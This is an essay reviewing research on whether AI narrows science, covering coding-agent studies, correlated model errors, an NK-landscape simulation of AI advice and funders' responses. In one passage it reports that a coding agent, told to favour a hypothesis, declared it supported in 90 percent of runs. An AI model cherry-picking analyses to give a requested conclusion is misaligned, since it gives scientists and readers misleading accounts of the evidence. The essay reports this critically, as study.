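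A reply to Messeri and Crockett, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls their criticism correct but incomplete. Scientists neglect many populations because cross-cultural studies are expensive and because some marginalised communities resist conventional recruitment. A language model that helps researchers overcome these barriers does not replace any participants, as long as the researchers check its work with people. This point is fair and fits the evidence better than a general verdict on AI in psychology would. A bad machine translation of a questionnaire can do damage, but a bilingual colleague can catch the error, while readers have no similar way to check an opinion that a model invents for a simulated villager.

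Crockett's 2026 *Daedalus* essay, *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, added a concern about who controls the tools. OpenAI has not disclosed what its models learned from, so scientists cannot easily work out whose views a model favours. Engineers also adjust commercial models without notice, so a bias measured in spring may have changed by autumn. Crockett thinks that such models entrench dominant viewpoints while hiding them, at a time when social scientists have begun to study a wider range of people. Researchers can avoid some of this secrecy, as Binz and colleagues did by building Centaur on an open model, but an open model can reflect just as narrow a standpoint as a closed one.

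### Whether many AI systems make many knowers

Even if no single model can represent everyone, a scientist could consult several, and models that disagreed in useful ways might partly substitute for a varied team. This matters more as AI moves from standing in for participants to doing the research. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes an AI system that devised, ran, analysed and wrote up a psychology experiment with minimal human oversight, in about 17 hours excluding data collection. All 288 participants were human, so any monoculture would be among the researchers.

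In one project, 73 teams of social scientists analysed identical data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same task to two coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run their own programs. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

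Claude Code averaged 53 estimates per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a human team. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, and no agent built a statistical model identical to a human team's. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' methodological diversity and Claude Code exceeded it.

Their own similarity scores support a more cautious conclusion. They recorded 174 possible decisions, such as which countries to include, and scored each pair of statistical models by the share of decisions on which the two models matched. A score of 1 means the models matched on every decision.

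| Pair of statistical models | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Two by human teams | about 0.45 |
| Two by Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Two by Codex | 0.70 |
| One by Claude Code, one by Codex | 0.55 |
| One by a human team, one by Codex | 0.45 |
| One by a human team, one by Claude Code | 0.38 |

Codex thus repeated itself much more than the human teams repeated one another. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled the humans, although they come from rival companies. The agents may have explored more statistical techniques than the human teams, but they usually applied them to a narrower set of countries. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10 percent of Claude Code's runs and 5 percent of Codex's.

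Alizadeh and colleagues also tried to give the agents a point of view by telling them that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Human researchers who favoured tougher immigration laws had produced slightly more negative estimates than neutral researchers did. The agents changed many of their methods, but their average estimates did not move, and the changes in method did not follow the pattern found among the human researchers. The result suggests that a prompt cannot turn an agent into the kind of researcher it describes, although most people would welcome an analyst whose estimates are not swayed by a prior belief.

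An instruction to pick results that favoured the hypothesis had a much larger effect on one agent, Claude Code. Its estimates changed little, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent. For Codex, the share rose only from 15 to 25 percent. A scientist who wants a particular answer could therefore get it from an agent that has tried dozens of methods, and the variety of methods would make the conclusion look more reliable than it is. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that one question put to two agents is a narrow base of evidence.

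Several models are also less useful as a panel if they make the same mistakes. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, tested models on realistic research scenarios in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. A review by Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, cites their finding that the errors of leading models from four companies had correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models failed on exactly the same questions. According to the review, Song, Lu and colleagues traced the overlap to shared training text, not to similar design. They also found that the best model varied from project to project, so the models were not interchangeable.

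When several models get the same question wrong, they do less harm if their answers differ, because the disagreement warns the user. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong option. They often did, especially when the models were more accurate. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

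A test on Colombian law shows the limits of consulting several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so the models did disagree in useful ways, but voting discarded correct answers that only a minority gave. Messeri and Crockett describe a similar weakness in human science, where innovative work by minority scholars often goes unused.

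Experts who learned from the same textbooks also share misconceptions, so correlated errors alone do not prove that a panel of models is narrower than a panel of scientists. The coding-agent study is better evidence because it measured variety in both agents and people. It found the agents more varied in some respects and less varied in others.

### Who gets to take part

AI also affects who does research. Kusumegi and colleagues found some of the largest gains in output among researchers who are not native English speakers. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI include fewer junior scientists.

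AI help with English should bring more standpoints into science. A biologist in Jakarta who used to spend weeks on her English can spend them on her next study, and reviewers have less excuse to dismiss her work for its prose. But Castellacci and colleagues cite evidence that non-Western authors adopted language models more readily and yet gained only modestly in visibility. They also fear a feedback loop, in which models reproduce the conventions of existing papers and the papers written with their help become training data for later models. Papers could then sound more alike even as the range of authors grew.

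The second change could remove standpoints, since Messeri and Crockett list career stage as one source of standpoint. Newcomers are often the ones who ask why a laboratory does things a certain way. Smaller teams do not necessarily mean fewer newcomers in a field, because the same number of people could be working in more teams. But if laboratories use AI for the tasks they once gave to beginners, and hire fewer beginners as a result, they will later have to choose their senior scientists from a smaller group.

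## When lost variety harms science, and what the authors recommend

A field can lose variety for good reasons, as medicine did when doctors gave up bloodletting for better treatments. An advocate of AI could therefore accept every measurement of narrowing and reply that scientists are agreeing on what works. Messeri and Crockett argue that a monoculture makes science more prone to errors and missed discoveries, but they give no test for telling harmful convergence from the useful kind.

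A method can be better for one team and worse for another, depending on what else each team does. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated a research community to find out when shared AI advice helps or does damage.

### How the simulation works

They used an NK landscape, a kind of model that biologists developed in the 1980s to study evolution. N is the number of choices in a strategy, and K is the number of other choices that affect the value of each one.

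In the simulation, 100 teams work on the same problem, each with a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no choices. A team developing a drug for a neglected disease, for example, must choose how to screen molecules, which animal to test the drug on and how to involve patients' communities. A strategy's score is the average value of its 20 choices, scaled so that the best possible strategy scores 1. In the main results, the value of each choice depends on nine of the others.

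The AI can advise on ten "computational" choices, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to interview patients. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how far a team could treat the two sets of choices as separate problems, which they call modularity. At a modularity of 1, the value of a computational choice depends only on other computational choices. At 0.6, it also depends on an average of four non-computational ones.

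Each team starts with a random strategy and has the expertise to experiment with only some of its choices, usually ten. In each round it has a 10 percent chance of looking at the teams it knows and copying the whole strategy of the best one, if that beats its own. Otherwise it either asks the AI or changes one choice at random, and it keeps the change only if its score rises. Every action takes a round, even if the team's strategy stays the same.

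In the basic version, the AI finds the highest-scoring team in the community and recommends that team's ten computational choices to every team that asks. It ignores the other ten choices, so its advice may work only alongside fieldwork that the asking team doesn't do.

### An invented example with two choices

Suppose a team wants to predict which patients will stop taking a drug. It has to choose a statistical model and a type of fieldwork. The scores in this example are invented.

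| Strategy | Model | Fieldwork | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | simple | short questionnaires | 0.7 |
| (1,0) | machine learning | short questionnaires | 0.4 |
| (0,1) | simple | long home visits | 0.3 |
| (1,1) | machine learning | long home visits | 0.9 |

The machine-learning model needs the detail that home visits provide. A team that pairs home visits with the simple model wastes money on detail the model can't use.

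A team at (0,0) is stuck because changing only its model would lower its score to 0.4, and changing only its fieldwork would lower it to 0.3. It would have to change both to reach 0.9. If another team is already at (1,1) and the AI recommends that team's machine-learning model, the first team sees that adopting the model alone would lower its score, and it has lost a round. With 20 choices, it might have used that round for a successful experiment of its own.

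Advice can also do harm when a team is right to accept it. Suppose nobody has found (1,1) yet, and the best team is at (0,0). A second team, at (1,0), asks the AI for advice, and it recommends the simple model. The second team's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, but now it is stuck as well. If it had experimented with its fieldwork instead, it would have reached 0.9, and other teams could have copied it.

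### When uniform advice helped

Fazelpour and colleagues ran each version of the simulation 1,000 times and compared it with an otherwise identical community without AI. To measure variety, they counted the choices on which each pair of teams differed, averaged the counts over all pairs, and added up the averages over the run. Uniform advice reduced variety in every setting, by 25 percent on average.

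Whether this did harm depended largely on modularity. When it was 0.8 or above, uniform advice could raise the community's final scores, especially when teams used the advice lightly or moderately. At 0.7 or below, the advice made little difference at best, and heavy use lowered scores.

Variety fell most in the separable problems, where scores could rise, so the objection that convergence can be progress is partly right. A loss of variety does not by itself show that science is worse off, and neither does Hao and colleagues' finding that papers using AI cover less ground than others. Whether that narrowing is harmful depends on whether scientists can answer the questions that suit AI without also working on the ones that don't.

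The teams' own abilities mattered too. AI brought early gains whether teams could experiment with five of their choices or with 15. Less capable communities kept a small benefit to the end, but more capable ones often ended up worse off, because their teams could have found better strategies without AI. A field that judges AI by its first results could easily miss the later loss. Individual scientists have even less reason to notice it, since they get the career rewards of using AI while the whole field bears the loss.

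Nearly all the simulated communities eventually settled on a single strategy, with or without AI. Variety helped by keeping teams searching longer before they agreed. The simulation therefore supports maintaining alternatives while a question is open, but it doesn't show that science should preserve every approach indefinitely.

### Randomised and personalised advice

Fazelpour and colleagues also tested two ways of making the advice less uniform. In the first, the AI picks a team at random from the top tenth and recommends that team's computational choices. This worked well for fully separable problems, even at high rates of use. It was useless or harmful when the halves of the problem depended on each other, because the AI still chose the advice without considering the rest of the asking team's strategy.

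The wider range of ideas that Evans found in reasoning models would therefore not be enough by itself, because it would only make AI more like the randomised adviser.

The second remedy was personalised advice, in which the AI looked at the asking team's whole strategy and recommended the one computational change that would improve it most. This brought substantial gains in settings where uniform advice was useless or harmful. At low rates of use, variety was about as high as in communities without AI, or slightly higher. Fazelpour and colleagues then tested an AI that copied all ten computational choices from another team, as the uniform adviser did, but picked the team whose choices best suited the asking team. It did much better than the uniform adviser, so the advantage seems to come from fitting the advice to the team.

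Personalised advice would still not help the team at (0,0), because the AI can change only the model, and that change makes the score worse. With ten computational choices there is usually something else to improve, but the AI cannot suggest new fieldwork to go with a new model. Personalised advice also helped more when teams spent more of their own experiments on choices the AI could not advise on. Laboratories that adopt such tools may therefore need more people who are good at fieldwork.

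### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated teams know at once whether a change would improve their research, so bad advice sets them back only one round. Real scientists may adopt a flawed method and discover the problem years later, especially if they asked an AI because they lacked the expertise to judge for themselves. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation probably understates the harm for this reason.

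The simulation probably overstates the benefits of personalisation. The personalised adviser is given every choice a team has made and the exact effect of each possible change. An adviser that sometimes recommended a random change did only slightly worse, but it too had a complete description of the team's strategy. Real laboratories have habits that nobody has written down, such as how a nurse gains a patient's trust. Scientists would have to record these habits before an AI could take them into account, and Messeri and Crockett argue that this kind of local detail gets lost when researchers turn everything into numbers. The simulation also leaves out the danger that personalised AI will reinforce what a scientist already believes.

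Finally, the simulation covers monocultures of knowing but not monocultures of knowers. The teams differ in strategy and expertise, but they have no standpoints and are all scored by the same rule, whereas real scientists from different backgrounds may disagree about what makes a good answer.

### What the 2024 article asks of scientists

Messeri and Crockett end their article with advice mostly for scientists. They ask researchers to be clear about why they want to use AI, since an Oracle carries different risks from a Surrogate, and to match the use to the risk, for instance by keeping to tasks they could do themselves. Keeping to such tasks is a good defence against misplaced trust, because someone who could have written a piece of code is more likely to notice when it is wrong.

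Using AI skilfully is a poor defence against monoculture because, as Messeri and Crockett concede, it helps AI-led research spread. In the simulation, many communities ended up worse off even though every team judged the AI's advice perfectly.

They also recommend working in diverse teams, and cite evidence that interdisciplinary teams do more valid and trustworthy AI research in biology and medicine. Teams may be tempted to use AI in place of a missing expert, but then nobody on the team can check its work. Diverse teams are the most direct remedy for a monoculture of knowers, provided that AI doesn't replace their members. They do less to prevent a monoculture of knowing, because uniform advice made the simulated teams more alike even though they began with different strategies and expertise.

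Messeri and Crockett warn about company-owned models because companies often treat their models as trade secrets and have goals that differ from those of science. In the 2026 *Daedalus* essay, Crockett gave more specific advice, urging social scientists to build tools for particular tasks and to insist on open models with clear documentation. Open models make it easier to find the decisions hidden inside a tool, but a field in which everyone uses the same open model is still a monoculture. A tool built for one task can still change a field's priorities, as AlphaFold did for the laboratories that determine protein structures.

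Messeri and Crockett also want young scientists to study the philosophy of science and the social study of science and technology. Messeri told Cummings that scientists learn to think about the technical aspects of new technology but get much less training in the social ones. Scientists who know how earlier methods narrowed a field may notice sooner when AI does the same. But it is unknown whether such teaching works, and scientists who see the problem still have to publish. Messeri and Crockett list ways of protecting scientists from illusions of understanding among the questions for future research.

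Finally, they recommend questioning the drive for output. They cite evidence that new ideas develop more slowly as the number of publications grows, and ask whether scientists want to produce so much. This recommendation comes closest to addressing the cause of the problem, since time-saving tools would spread more slowly if universities and funders cared less about quantity. But they don't propose another way to decide whom to hire or fund.

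The pressure has grown since they wrote. Applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* gives increases ranging from 14 percent for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142 percent for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The researchers who produced the figures think AI played a significant part, though they allow for other causes.

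### What the authors later asked of institutions

In an interview after the article appeared, Crockett told Scientific American that funders, journal editors and universities should keep a diverse portfolio of research and avoid putting all their resources into a single AI approach. Crockett also said they might in future have to protect money for research that AI tools cannot address. Messeri, also interviewed after publication, asked for openness about who pays for AI in science and who benefits, because universities and publishers were forming partnerships with AI companies. Harvey reports in *AI and unintended consequences* that Messeri also worried that institutions would overinvest in AI and overlook qualitative work.

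Funding a varied portfolio best fits the problem, because a funder is one of the few bodies that can see the overall result of many separate decisions and change it. The simulation offers some support, since communities did best with a moderate amount of AI, whichever kind of advice they received. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest limiting how often researchers consult AI. They also suggest that funders consider paying directly for work such as patient interviews when that work is what is really in short supply.

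However, funders that want variety would have to compare proposals with one another and consider what each adds. Reviewers who judge each proposal on its own merits could approve a hundred good projects that all address the same kind of question. The scientists in Evans's study also preferred ideas that resembled their own, and valued likely truth over novelty. Evans's simulations suggest that distinctively human ideas are especially valuable in crowded fields, so those fields might be a good place to start.

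Journals could help by publishing more null results, so that other teams learn when an approach has failed. Evans analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT's release. The timing does not prove that AI was responsible, but researchers are less likely to discover a shared mistake when their field publishes fewer failures.

Protected funding raises the question of what AI cannot do. In 2024, Crockett's answer was that it cannot do qualitative research or any research on human thought and behaviour. That was too broad, as Crockett's own laboratory has used machine learning to study how people talk on social media. Crockett's 2026 essay offers a better criterion by calling for continued investment in qualitative and ethnographic work, because it helps explain parts of social life that are hard to quantify. A fund for particular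 methods would not have to be redefined each time AI improved.

Openness about funding is easier to achieve but less effective. Crockett writes that social scientists increasingly turn to technology companies as public money becomes scarce, and that this favours questions that suit automated tools and the companies' interests. Disclosure helps readers judge the results, but it doesn't give scientists another way to fund research on different questions. Crockett therefore also wants to encourage research independent of the industry.

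### What institutions have done

*Nature* responded within days. The journal's editorial of 14 March 2024 called the article "a timely and disturbing warning", according to Messeri's web page *AI and science*. *Nature* also told all scientists to be alert to the risks of seeing AI as superhuman. But as of late 2026, no major funder or journal appears to have adopted a policy that explicitly acts on the advice about monocultures.

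The closest responses concern transparency. *A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, sets out what researchers should report about their use of language models. Crockett, one of its more than 70 authors, also wrote a comment with McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026). That comment, *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, recommends open models and standard reporting in psychology. Better reporting makes hidden decisions visible, but it does not stop many studies from using the same method.

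Public money has been moving towards AI. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) provides €600 million for computing power and aims to double annual investment in AI to more than €3 billion, according to Digital Watch's *EU strengthens AI in science with new strategy*. Aiken (2026) describes resources in the United States flowing to AI-driven research while other research faces threats to its funding.

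Britain's main public funder, UK Research and Innovation, has a separate budget for curiosity-driven research. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Policy update* (2026) reports that this budget will stay almost flat, at £3.65 billion in 2026–27 and £3.64 billion in 2029–30, which is a cut after inflation. The funder did not create the budget to protect research from AI, and scientists can presumably spend it on AI projects.

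To set norms for their field, mathematicians have issued a joint statement on AI, the Leiden Declaration, and have warned against making research too dependent on technology that a few corporations own, according to The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs*. The article urges neuroscientists to write their own statement, because whatever researchers quietly start doing soon becomes normal. A statement by a whole field suits this problem better than rules for a single laboratory, but it has little force unless funders and employers also act on it.

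AI companies are asking funders for different measures. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls for new ways to check AI-generated ideas, access to AI agents for scientists, datasets that agents can use, and help for peer review. These measures would remove obstacles to AI-led research, but their effect on variety would depend on how funders carried them out. Preparing more data on subjects that already have plenty would probably crowd those subjects further, while preparing data on neglected subjects might draw scientists to them, as AlphaFold drew biologists to proteins whose structures nobody had solved.
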